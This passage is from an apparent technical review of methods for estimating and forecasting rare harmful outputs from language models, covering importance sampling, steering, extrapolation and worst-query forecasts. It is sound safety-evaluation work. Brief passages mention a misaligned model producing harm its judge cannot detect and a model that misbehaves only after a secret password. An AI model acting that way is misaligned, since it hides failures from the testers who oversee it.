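No pool held more than 100,000 different queries, so the experiments did not test forecasts for the millions or billions of queries that a deployed model receives. Jones and colleagues explain that generating and scoring that many would have been prohibitively expensive. Developers would most need forecasts at that scale, but nobody has checked these longest extrapolations, which are also the most likely to go wrong.

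## Estimating a query's harm probability directly

Jones and colleagues mostly forecast proxies, because measuring the harm probability directly takes many outputs. Several newer methods need fewer outputs. They estimate this probability for one query at a time, so any of them could supply the values a forecast starts from.

### What naive sampling costs

If a query has harm probability p and a tester draws k outputs, about kp of them will be harmful. That count varies from run to run by about its own square root, so the typical relative error of the estimate is

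√(kp) / kp = 1 / √(kp)

Getting the error down to 10% therefore requires about 100 harmful outputs. At p = 10⁻⁴, the tester has to draw a million outputs to get that many. Doing this for all 313 StrongREJECT queries would take 313 million outputs, a hundred times as many as Angell and colleagues drew from each model in their large sampling experiment. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a single query with p = 10⁻⁹ would require about 100 billion outputs.

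When the harm probability p is low, a small sample can't give an estimate close to it, even by luck. With 500 outputs and p = 10⁻⁴, there is a 95% chance that none is harmful, which gives an estimate of zero. If one is harmful, the estimate is 0.002, which is 20 times too high.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model, the proposal model, which produces harmful outputs often. It then corrects for the change of model. Let P(o | x) be the probability that the original model gives output o to query x, and Q(o | x) the probability that the proposal model does. The harm probability is the sum of P over all harmful outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q leaves the sum unchanged:

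p(x) = Σ P(o | x) J(x, o) = Σ Q(o | x) × [P(o | x) / Q(o | x)] × J(x, o)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal model. Each harmful output counts as its weight, w = P/Q, and each harmless one counts as zero. With k outputs o₁ to oₖ from the proposal model, the estimate is

(1/k) × [ w(o₁) J(x, o₁) + … + w(oₖ) J(x, oₖ) ]

The tester can compute both probabilities exactly by running each finished output through the two models, just as for a fixed sentence.

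Suppose the judge flags pizza recipes with pineapple, which are all either Hawaiian pizzas or dessert pizzas. The original model produces each kind with probability 0.00005, so p is 0.0001. For simplicity, we treat each kind as a single output. If a proposal model produces each kind a quarter of the time, each has a weight of 0.00005 / 0.25 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 recipes from this model will contain pineapple, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, equal to p. The typical error is about 4.5% of p, and naive sampling would need five million recipes to do as well.

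The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is exactly p, as long as the proposal model has some chance of producing every harmful output that the original can produce. This requirement is called the support condition. If the proposal model never wrote a dessert recipe, the estimate would settle at 0.00005, half the true value, no matter how many recipes the tester drew. Language models normally meet the condition because they give every token at least a tiny probability, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. But meeting it offers little protection, because giving a harmful output a tiny probability can be almost as bad as giving it none.

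### How a poor proposal model misleads

Suppose a second proposal model writes Hawaiian recipes half the time and almost never writes dessert recipes.

| | Good proposal | Poor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a Hawaiian recipe | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a dessert recipe | 0.25 | 0.00001 |
| Weight of a Hawaiian recipe | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of a dessert recipe | 0.0002 | 5 |
| Usual estimate from 500 outputs | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

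With the poor proposal, 99.5% of runs contain no dessert recipe and give about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a single dessert recipe with a weight of 5 pushes the estimate to about 0.01, 100 times the true value. The average over all runs is still 0.0001, so the method is unbiased, but a tester who does one run will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error with a formula for the squared relative error:

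(1/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

Here r is the share of the proposal model's outputs that are harmful, and χ² (chi-square) measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful outputs departs from the original model's. χ² is zero when the two mixes match. In the example, r is about a half for both proposals, but χ² is zero for the good one and about 12,500 for the poor one. With 500 outputs, the poor proposal has a relative error of about 700%, compared with 450% for naive sampling, even though about half of its outputs are harmful.

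A typical run gives no sign of this. It contains about 250 pineapple recipes with identical weights, and the usual calculation from those weights would give an estimated error of 4.5%. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size, the standard diagnostic, also cannot detect harmful outputs that the run missed.

Long outputs make a match harder, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal model makes every token of a 200-token output 5% more likely than the original model does, the two models' probabilities for the whole output differ by a factor of about 17,000.

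### How Angell and colleagues build the proposal model

Angell and colleagues create the proposal model with activation steering. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of examples, such as sycophantic and ordinary answers, gives a direction. Shifting the activations along that direction while the model writes makes one of the two kinds of output more likely. Steering requires no training, and the tester can vary its strength.

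Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but also moves the model further from the original, so the weights vary more. Mixing and switching both limit this variation. Mixing makes each token's probability a weighted average of the steered and original models' probabilities. If the original model's share is α, no token can have a ratio P/Q above 1/α. With switching, the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model finishes the output. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. With an equal mixture and a switch after ten tokens, no output can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Switching works especially well for refusals, because a model's first few words often determine whether it will help.

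That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the steering, the share of the original model and the point of the switch. The ideal proposal model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original. Every output would then have a weight of exactly p, and one would be enough. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the answer, but the cross-entropy method finds the available settings that come closest to it:

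1. Draw outputs under many randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the harmful ones, and weight each by how likely it is under the original model relative to the settings that produced it.
3. Choose the settings that make this weighted collection most probable.

The search can score every candidate setting on the same outputs, so it needs no further sampling. On StrongREJECT, Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of the queries and then used one proposal model for the whole benchmark. This avoids a separate search for each query, but a proposal model that covers the harmful answers to most queries well may still miss harmful answers to an unusual query.

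### How well the estimates matched

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with harm rates from 10,000 naive samples per query, for the five models in their earlier sampling experiment. They report that importance sampling matched these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. For all five models, the settings the search chose gave smaller errors than the other steering strengths they tried.

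They also tested queries that don't ask for anything harmful, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Twenty queries invited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 20 invited hallucination (making up facts). One of the hallucination queries was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

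The reference rates are a weak check on the smallest probabilities. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give an estimate of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the estimate. One harmful output in 10,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, but the interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so close agreement with such a reference would be partly luck.

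Angell and colleagues also left out every query with no harmful outputs in the reference sample, which leaves only 56 of the 313 for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore supports the method for probabilities of about 0.001 and above, gives weaker support near 10⁻⁴, and does not test anything much rarer. For one query, they estimate Phi-4's harm probability at 5 × 10⁻¹². This could be right, but it could also be too low because the proposal model missed the most likely kinds of harmful answer.

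### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but without weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models between the safe and unsafe versions, measures how often the less safe ones comply with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model.

Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. At each token, Pernice and Aranguri mix the two models' scores:

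α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits)

At α = 0 the model is the less safe one, and at α = 1 it is the original. They start at α = 0.95 and move toward the less safe model in steps of 0.05, drawing ten outputs at each step, until at least half comply. Then they move back toward the original, drawing up to 100 outputs per step, and stop when none complies. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1. For example, let pineapple in a pizza recipe stand in for compliance. If 30% of recipes contain pineapple at α = 0.5 and 3% do at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and the line gives a rate of about 0.095% at α = 1.

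Extending a straight line assumes that the logarithm of the rate stays linear in α. Pernice and Aranguri observed that it was roughly linear for compliance rates below 50%, and they caution that this may not hold elsewhere. For any single fixed output, mixing logits makes the curve bend downward as α rises, so an extended line would give too high a value. The total harm probability is a sum over many outputs, which can bend the curve the other way. The two effects may not cancel, and if they don't, drawing more outputs at each step will not remove the error, whereas importance sampling converges on the true value with enough outputs.

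They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful queries. They took the queries that had produced no compliant output in 100 tries and predicted which would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random query that produced a compliant output above a random query that did not. Logit Path Extrapolation matched naive sampling's score with up to 30 times fewer outputs and beat importance sampling.

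This 30-fold saving is not directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report. A ranking score doesn't depend on the size of the estimates, so multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave the score unchanged. The importance sampling in this test also drew whole outputs from the less safe model, with no mixing, switching or search for good settings, so the weights must have varied widely. A fair comparison would use a tuned proposal model and measure how far each estimate was from the true rate.

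### Sampling without a proposal model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to study rare molecular events. It starts with one output, cuts it at a random point, and has the original model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring outputs with a higher score on the property of interest. Repeating this many times produces a chain of outputs, a procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The chain eventually samples from a tilted distribution, in which the probability of each output is proportional to

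P(o | x) × e^(λ × score)

where λ sets the strength of the tilt. Dorman and colleagues ran chains at several strengths and combined them with ordinary samples, using a technique from chemistry that works out how much each tilt distorted the probabilities and removes the distortion. The tilt depends only on the score, so the calculation does not need the model's token probabilities.

The experiment used a model with eight million parameters, trained on children's stories, and measured how hard its stories were to read and how improbable their wording was. The method could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. Estimates of the lowest probabilities were rough, and some changed by nearly 100% when the chains were twice as long. Many of the stories scored as hardest to read just repeated a syllable dozens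 of times, which shows that a search for extreme scores can find flaws in the score instead of the behaviour the tester was looking for.

Harm is harder to estimate this way than readability, because most outputs are harmless and the chain has no gradual score to guide it. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a smoother substitute score. Yang and colleagues tested the method on the appearance of particular words, using a limited compute budget. It worked for moderately rare words but found none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

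*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also uses only the original model. Its method generates many outputs in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to end in harm. It copies texts in the small groups and drops some from the large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. More of the remaining computation then goes to rare openings that seem likely to lead to harm. The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisy.

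Liu and colleagues report smaller errors than with Angell and colleagues' method, but their evidence is weak. For one StrongREJECT query on Llama-3.1-8B, with a harm probability of 2.6%, the average of five runs was off by 14% with Liu and colleagues' method and by 31% with Angell and colleagues'. However, only 2.3% of outputs from the proposal model used in the latter method were harmful, so that model was no less safe than the original and could not have improved the estimate. A harm probability of 2.6% is also high enough to estimate by naive sampling.

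They tested rarer events using a small story-writing model and an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Their method was about twice as efficient as naive sampling, but the typical error of one run was still larger than the probability being estimated. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more between runs than those from naive sampling would have.

### Rarer events with known probabilities

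When harm is very rare, nobody knows the right answer for any of these tests. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the probability that a given word appears in an output. At each position in an ordinary output, the model already gives the probability that the word comes next. They added these probabilities up until the word appeared, and the average of the sums is exactly the probability they wanted. Every output therefore contributes, even if the word never appears, and they could measure probabilities near 10⁻⁹ to within about 1%. The same method would make the keyword counts in Jones and colleagues' smaller experiment much less noisy, at least for keywords of one token. It does not work for a judge that has to read the whole output.

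The paper's own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal model instead of steering it. The training rewards a signal that correlates with the event and penalises departures from the original model. On GPT-2 Small, for words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, about 1,100 outputs were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with about 92 million for naive sampling. Including training, the method used about 950 times less compute than naive sampling.

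Training takes the same amount of compute however common the event is, so it reduces total compute only when the event is rare. The table shows results for ten-token outputs that had to contain three given words in a set order, with the same accuracy target. A saving below 1 means the method took more compute than naive sampling.

| Probability of the event | Outputs, naive sampling | Outputs, trained proposal | Saving in compute, including training |
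|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

These results are the best evidence that importance sampling can work for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. However, they come from small models and very short outputs, and the researchers had an exact list of words to aim for, which doesn't exist for real harm.

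Yang and colleagues argue that Angell and colleagues' method cannot estimate these probabilities because it needs examples of the behaviour to build and tune the proposal model. This objection is stronger for behaviours that nobody has yet seen than for harmful requests. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues find the steering direction by contrasting harmful and harmless queries, and they get harmful outputs for tuning from the steered models.

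### Access to the model

Activation steering requires the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but most outside testers of commercial models can't. Logit Path Extrapolation requires the logits of both the model and a less safe version of it, which developers often have and outsiders usually don't.

Dorman and colleagues say that their method needs only completions, so researchers could use it through an ordinary commercial interface. Liu and colleagues also offer a version that sorts unfinished texts by the judge's score alone. However, both methods require the model to continue a partly written output, which some commercial interfaces no longer allow. Eshra and colleagues estimated rare behaviour in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the outside. But they measured how often artificially generated prompts led to excessively long outputs under greedy decoding, rather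 than the harm probability of a single query. For a model that accepts only complete queries, outside testers still have to use naive sampling.

### When judge errors outnumber harmful outputs

None of these methods corrects the judge's false positives. Suppose a judge mistakes pine nuts for pineapple in one of every 10,000 ordinary recipes, while the true rate of pineapple is one in a million. With enough outputs, naive sampling and importance sampling will both converge to a rate of about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

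In a short run, though, importance sampling can avoid mistaken flags. If the proposal model writes ordinary recipes a tenth as often as the original, a mistaken flag comes up once in 100,000 outputs and has a weight of 10. A run of 500 outputs then has a 99.5% chance of containing no mistaken flags and giving an estimate near the true one in a million. In the other 0.5% of runs, one mistakenly flagged pine-nut recipe raises the estimate to about 0.02.

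This complicates the comparison with reference rates from naive sampling. If importance sampling gives a much lower rate than the reference, the proposal model may have missed a kind of harm, or the outputs flagged in the naive sample may be judge errors. The tester has to read the flagged outputs to tell which. Importance sampling makes this easier because it produces many flagged outputs, and the weights show how much each one contributes to the estimate. Checking only the few with the largest weights may cover most of the estimate.

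Steering can also cause judge errors, because a steered model may write muddled text of a kind the judge rarely has to rate. In the sycophancy and hallucination tests, Angell and colleagues counted an output only if the judge also rated it coherent. Missed harmful outputs do less damage to a rough estimate than false positives, because a judge that misses half of all harmful outputs makes the estimate too low by a factor of two. The exception is a kind of harm that the judge never detects, which Angell and colleagues warn a capable misaligned model might produce.

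Judges and definitions of harm also change. Liu and colleagues point out that a proposal model tuned to one definition may rarely produce the outputs that only a broader definition counts as harmful. In one test, they lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate that was 58% too low, while most versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%.

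### Reasoning and conversations

Angell and colleagues tested only single queries on models that do not reason before answering, but they give formulas for extending the method to reasoning models and to conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight covers the chain of reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge is given only the answer. For a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights of all the model's turns, with another model generating the user's turns.

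The formulas are correct, but the weights are hard to control for long outputs. If two models differ by just 1% per token in the same direction, their probabilities for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning differ by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹. Switching back to the original model early would prevent this, but the tokens that determine whether a reasoning model helps may come only after thousands of others, long after the steering has stopped. The other studies don't show whether the weights stay manageable for long outputs, since Yang and colleagues' longest output had 50 tokens and Dorman and colleagues' had 100.

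Logit Path Extrapolation may work better because it only counts failures and doesn't compute weights. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole conversations, or to an automated attacker that makes repeated attempts, scoring each as a pass or fail at the end. They have not tried this, and the failure rate over a long conversation may not follow a straight line. They also don't state whether Qwen 3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, did so in their tests.

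## What direct estimates change in a forecast

A developer who can estimate harm probabilities directly but has limited computation must still choose between precise estimates for a few queries and rough estimates for many. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to forecast. Precise estimates add little to a forecast of the mean harm rate, but forecasts of worst-query risk or behaviour frequency depend on them.

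### The mean rate

Suppose testers draw m queries at random and sample k outputs for each. Let Y be the share of one query's outputs that are harmful. For a query with harm probability p, Y averages p and has variance p(1 − p)/k. Across all queries, the variance of Y is the variance of p plus the average of p(1 − p)/k. The estimated mean rate is the average of m independent values of Y, so its variance is

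Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

The first term comes from the luck of which queries are in the test, and the second from the randomness of the outputs. Sampling more outputs per query reduces only the second. If the testers can afford N outputs in total, then m = N/k, and the variance becomes

( k × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] ) / N

This is smallest when k is 1. If new queries cost nothing, testers should therefore sample one output for each of N queries.

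Suppose one query in 100 has a 10% chance of producing a harmful output and the rest never do. The mean rate of harmful outputs is then 0.001.

| Test | Standard error, as a share of the true mean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, one output each | 100% |
| 1,000 queries, 100 outputs each | 33% |
| 1,000 queries, harm probabilities known exactly | 31% |
| 100,000 queries, one output each | 10% |

Sampling one output from each of 100,000 queries gives a better estimate than knowing the exact probability of a harmful output for each of 1,000. A test of 1,000 queries contains about ten of the bad queries, give or take three, and measuring them more precisely does not change that number. Testing more queries is also better than measuring each one more precisely when estimating expected aggregate risk, which depends only on the mean and the number of queries.

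Direct estimates are more useful for the mean when queries are scarce. If each new query costs as much as c outputs, perhaps because an expert has to write it, the best number of outputs per query is the square root of c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p). In the example, this is about 30 when c is 100. If testers only want to compare two models on the 313 StrongREJECT queries, the first term disappears because those queries are the whole population. All the remaining error comes from sampling outputs, and importance sampling can reduce it.

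### The highest of many noisy rates

Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency depend on the harm probabilities of individual queries, so a single output per query is not enough, and even a moderate number can mislead. Suppose 1,000 queries each have a harm probability of 0.001, and testers sample 100 outputs for each. Any one query has a 0.46% chance of producing two or more harmful outputs, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will do so. The highest observed rate would then be at least 0.02, or twenty times the true probability. With a threshold of 0.015, the true behaviour frequency is zero, but about one query in 215 would appear to exceed the threshold.

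The Gumbel-tail method makes this overestimate worse. In a typical run of this example, about five of the ten highest observed rates are 2% and five are 1%. The line through them forecasts a worst harm probability of 18% among 100,000 queries, although every query's true probability is 0.1%. With 10,000 outputs per query, the highest observed rate would be around 0.22%, still twice the true probability, and the test would take ten million outputs.

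Testers can remedy this with less compute by sampling in two rounds. Because the forecast uses only the ten highest values, they can make a rough estimate for every query and then measure the highest-ranked queries again with many fresh outputs. They have to discard those queries' first-round outputs, because some of them ranked high by chance. Jones and colleagues suggest a related way to save compute, which is to stop sampling any query that is unlikely to finish among the highest.

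The shortlist should be much longer than ten, because a rough screen also misses queries that belong on it. Schwarzer and Niekum measured this in a simple game in which a program has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. They ranked the grid layouts by the program's average result over a few attempts and compared this ranking with the exact one. They correctly identified about 16% of the riskiest layouts with one attempt per layout, and 68% with 32 attempts.

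Jones and colleagues came closest to a Gumbel-tail forecast of harm probabilities when they counted keywords in 100 or 500 sampled outputs per query. Sampling noise affected both their forecast and the "actual" worst-query risk they compared it with. That risk was the highest sampled rate in the deployment set, so it, like the forecast, was probably too high, and the two could match partly because they shared this error. The distortion should be modest where the rates were large, since at a true rate of 30% the standard error from 100 outputs is under five percentage points. The design would not work for harm that occurs in one in 1,000 outputs.

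### What importance sampling errors do to the fitted line

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities too small to measure with 100 ordinary outputs, but with a poor proposal model most estimates are too low and a few are far too high. The earlier pizza example can show how these errors affect a forecast. In that example, the harm probability is 10⁻⁶ at one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ at one in 1,000. Suppose nine of the ten fitted points are exact and only the estimate for the riskiest query is wrong.

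| Estimate for the riskiest query | Forecast for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 0.0036 |
| Half the true value | 0.0096 |
| Exact | 0.017 |
| Twice the true value | 0.032 |
| 100 times too high | 0.59 |

An estimate that is 100 times too low cuts the forecast to about a fifth of its value, because the query drops to tenth place and the others move up. An estimate that is 100 times too high raises the forecast 35-fold, because the top point is then far above the rest and the fitted line tilts towards it.

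Testers can catch overestimates fairly easily. If importance sampling estimates a query's probability of harmful output at 0.01, then 1,000 ordinary outputs should include about ten harmful ones, and if none turns up, the estimate is too high. Underestimates are harder to find because a second run with the same proposal model will probably miss the same kind of harm and agree with the first. Angell and colleagues use one proposal model for a whole benchmark, so a kind of harm it misses could make many estimates too low.

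The best published accuracy for very rare events comes from Yang and colleagues, who report that with 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates for words with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The double logarithm in the Gumbel-tail score reduces the effect of such errors on the score. At a probability of 10⁻⁷, overestimating by a factor of 16 raises the score about as much as tripling the number of queries does in the pizza example. But in a test of 1,000 queries, about 50 estimates would be off by more than that factor.

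Moderate errors of this kind matter less than chance differences in which queries the test includes. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the forecast error for a deployment about 20 times the size of the test, assuming a perfectly straight tail and exact scores. The typical error is equivalent to getting the number of queries wrong by a factor of 25. They also show that no other method in a broad class of extrapolations from the ten highest scores could reduce this below a factor of about ten. On the same scale, doubling a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ in the pizza example is equivalent to a factor of only 1.6.

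The trade-off for the tail is therefore similar to the one for the mean. Once the estimate for each leading query is accurate to within a factor of two or three, testing more queries will usually improve the forecast more than sampling more outputs for the same ones. Better estimates also can't account for a dangerous kind of query that is missing from the test.

### One request in many wordings

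Angell and colleagues' experiment with 25 paraphrases per query shows that even a precise estimate of one query's harm probability reveals little about a deployment. On Phi-4, the estimated harm probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one original query and 0.0015 for its most harmful paraphrase. On Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same original was zero, but one paraphrase reached 0.14.

Users word the same request in different ways, so a deployment forecast needs the average over all the wordings they use. For the query whose estimate on Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when reworded, the average over all 26 versions would be 0.7% even if the other 24 paraphrases never produced harm. That is nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original. Real users do not choose among wordings evenly, so 0.7% is not a forecast, but it shows that a very precise estimate for a benchmark query can be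 almost useless for predicting how often the underlying request produces harm.

Some of these shifts may be smaller than they look. The estimate for the worst of 25 paraphrases is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so it will tend to be too high. Angell and colleagues checked for this by drawing 200 new ordinary outputs for the worst paraphrases, and they report that the observed rates agree with the estimates. But their comparison leaves out estimates of zero, which may have removed some of the worst overestimates. The paraphrases are also not perfectly equivalent to the originals. At least one published example omits the second of the original's two questions, and a model might reasonably treat the shorter version differently. Neither point can explain away the main result, because in new samples the worst paraphrases produced harm for about four to six times as many queries as the originals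 did.

Testers can apply the variance formula to wordings too. For a given number of outputs, they get the best estimate of the mean by using a new request in a new wording for each output. Rewording old benchmark queries takes less work but is second best, because it covers the variation in wording without adding new requests.

### The forecast for held-out rewrites

Angell and colleagues argue that estimates for many queries can together predict the risk from untested queries. They pooled all 7,725 paraphrases and split them at random, using 30% as the test and 70% as a simulated deployment. They estimated F from the test and used their formula, 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, to forecast how likely the worst deployment query was to exceed τ. They describe the match between forecast and outcome as reliable at several thresholds, but they show it in a graph and give no numerical error.

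This is weak evidence that the method can forecast a real deployment. The held-out paraphrases were new wordings of requests already in the test. Each original had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all 25 would land on the same side of the split was about one in 7,500. A harder and more realistic test would put all versions of a request on one side, so the forecast would have to cover requests the testers had never tried.

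The deployment was also only 2.3 times the size of the test, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments up to 900 times larger. At that ratio, two random parts of one pool will nearly always look alike. If one in 100 of the 7,725 paraphrases exceeds some threshold, the shares in the two parts will typically differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. The parts would match this closely even if the harm estimates were badly wrong, since both contain the same kind of estimate.

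The most serious limitation is that the formula assigns no chance to a harm probability above the highest in the test. In 70% of random splits, the riskiest paraphrase in the pool falls in the held-out part. For any threshold between the highest harm probability in the test and that paraphrase's harm probability, the formula forecasts zero chance that a query exceeds the threshold, even though one does. With a deployment 1,000 times the size of the test, the riskiest query would be outside the test 99.9% of the time.

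### The combination that nobody has tested

The obvious next step is to use direct estimates as the input to a method that can extrapolate. Angell and colleagues propose this, but they did not fit a Gumbel tail to their estimates, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have published a forecast made this way.

Several later papers take related approaches. Yang et al. and Liu et al. estimate rare outputs for one fixed input and do not extrapolate to new ones. Schwarzer and Niekum do extrapolate, but in their language model experiments they do so from the exact probability of a single token. Eshra et al. estimate the tail over a distribution of prompts by sampling through a series of increasingly severe events instead of extending a line.

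It is unknown how much direct estimates would improve on proxies. An experiment could measure this without hazardous material by using Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, in which a model must not reveal a password given in its system prompt. The proxy would be the probability that the reply begins with the password, and the harm would be the password appearing anywhere in the reply. A text search can detect the password, so judge errors would not affect the result. The two measures differ because many leaks occur later in the reply.

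The testers would write about 100,000 prompts, keep all the variants of one attack together, and set aside 1,000 prompts as the test. They would then make five forecasts of the highest leak probability among the other 99,000, fitting the same kind of line each time to:

1. the proxy for the 1,000 test prompts;
2. importance sampling estimates for the same prompts;
3. rates from ordinary sampling that used the same amount of computation as the second forecast;
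4. near-exact rates, from tens of thousands of ordinary outputs for each leading prompt;
5. the proxy for as many prompts as the computation in the second forecast would pay for, drawn from a separate pool.

For a fair comparison, the testers should measure a few dozen prompts both ways and use the results to convert the proxy's values into leak probabilities before fitting the line. Without this conversion, the proxy could forecast less accurately than direct estimates because of an error that is easy to correct.

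Finding the true answer would take the most sampling. Drawing 10,000 outputs for each of the 99,000 prompts would require nearly a billion outputs. Screening each prompt with 100 outputs, then drawing 10,000 fresh outputs for the 500 prompts that leaked most often, would require about 15 million, roughly five times as many as Angell and colleagues drew from each model in their sampling experiment. A prompt with a 5% leak probability has less than a 1% chance of producing no leaks in the screen. The screen would be much less reliable if the worst prompt leaked only once in 1,000 tries, so the game should be easy enough for some attacks to work fairly often.

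Comparing the fourth forecast with the second would separate the two sources of error. If the fourth were much more accurate, importance sampling would be the main source of the second's error. If both were equally far from the truth, the error would come from the straight-line fit or from which queries happened to be sampled, and more accurate estimates would not help. Repeating the comparison over many random splits would show how often each forecast was too low, which matters more to a developer than the average error.

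The fifth forecast may be the hardest for direct estimates to beat. Scoring the proxy takes one pass over perhaps 100 tokens, while producing 500 outputs of 64 tokens each means generating 32,000 tokens. With the same computation, the testers could score the proxy on hundreds of times more prompts, possibly more than the simulated deployment contains. These prompts would be far more likely to include rare kinds of attack, and the forecast would need little or no extrapolation. It would still have some error because it measures the first word of the reply instead of the leak, and nobody yet knows whether that error is larger than the extrapolation error it avoids.

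## Searching the space of queries for rare failures

A developer who only wants the average harm rate can sample one output from each of many random queries, but if very few queries ever fail, nearly all the samples will come from queries that don't. Several research groups therefore test failure-prone queries more often than they would come up by chance, then reweight the results to correct for this. This applies importance sampling to queries, whereas Angell and colleagues apply it to the outputs of a fixed query.

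### Rare tokens in very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) considers a simple form of the problem, in which the goal is to estimate how often a given token is a model's top choice for the next token after a random input. With greedy decoding, each input either always produces the token or never does, so the token's average probability across inputs is the share of inputs that produce it.

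The experiments used three transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as strings of randomly chosen English words or fragments of Python code. To find each token's true probability, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and source. They picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 inputs, usually too few for naive sampling to find the token even once.

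Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate how changing each input token would affect the target token's score, and favour inputs that raise it. One method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other repeatedly changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that produce the target only in combination. Each input that triggers the target gets the usual weight, P/Q, where P is here the input's probability under the original distribution and Q is its probability under the new one.

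Wu and Hilton's other two methods estimate the probability of a rare output without having to find an input that triggers it. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the top score on ordinary inputs and fits a normal curve to these gaps. The other splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,000 inputs provide over four billion combinations, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event.

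The table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors into factors, so a 5 means a typical estimate was five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same well-chosen guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, one change at a time | 6 | 6 | 5 |

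Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically off by a factor of five, which is not a great improvement on a factor of 14 for a fixed guess. The figures also make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the raw estimates, partly to deal with estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that a tester would not have those probabilities. In its comparison on the same tokens, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest ones, while recombined activations tended to overestimate. Since overestimates are usually safer, the most accurate method on average may not be the best choice.

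Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic target because a developer could filter it out. Real harm usually takes many tokens, which the model samples at random. Wu and Hilton note that the target could be a more complex event, such as a second model's verdict that a program contains bugs, so a judge's verdict that an output is harmful would also qualify. But their searches rely on knowing how each input token affects one output token's score, and there is no equivalent for a long sampled output.

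Any search would fail if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, even though the probability of that output is easy to calculate. A search would also miss the failures of a model that misbehaved only after a long secret password, and the estimated probability of misbehavior would be zero.

### Arithmetic mistakes with a common cause

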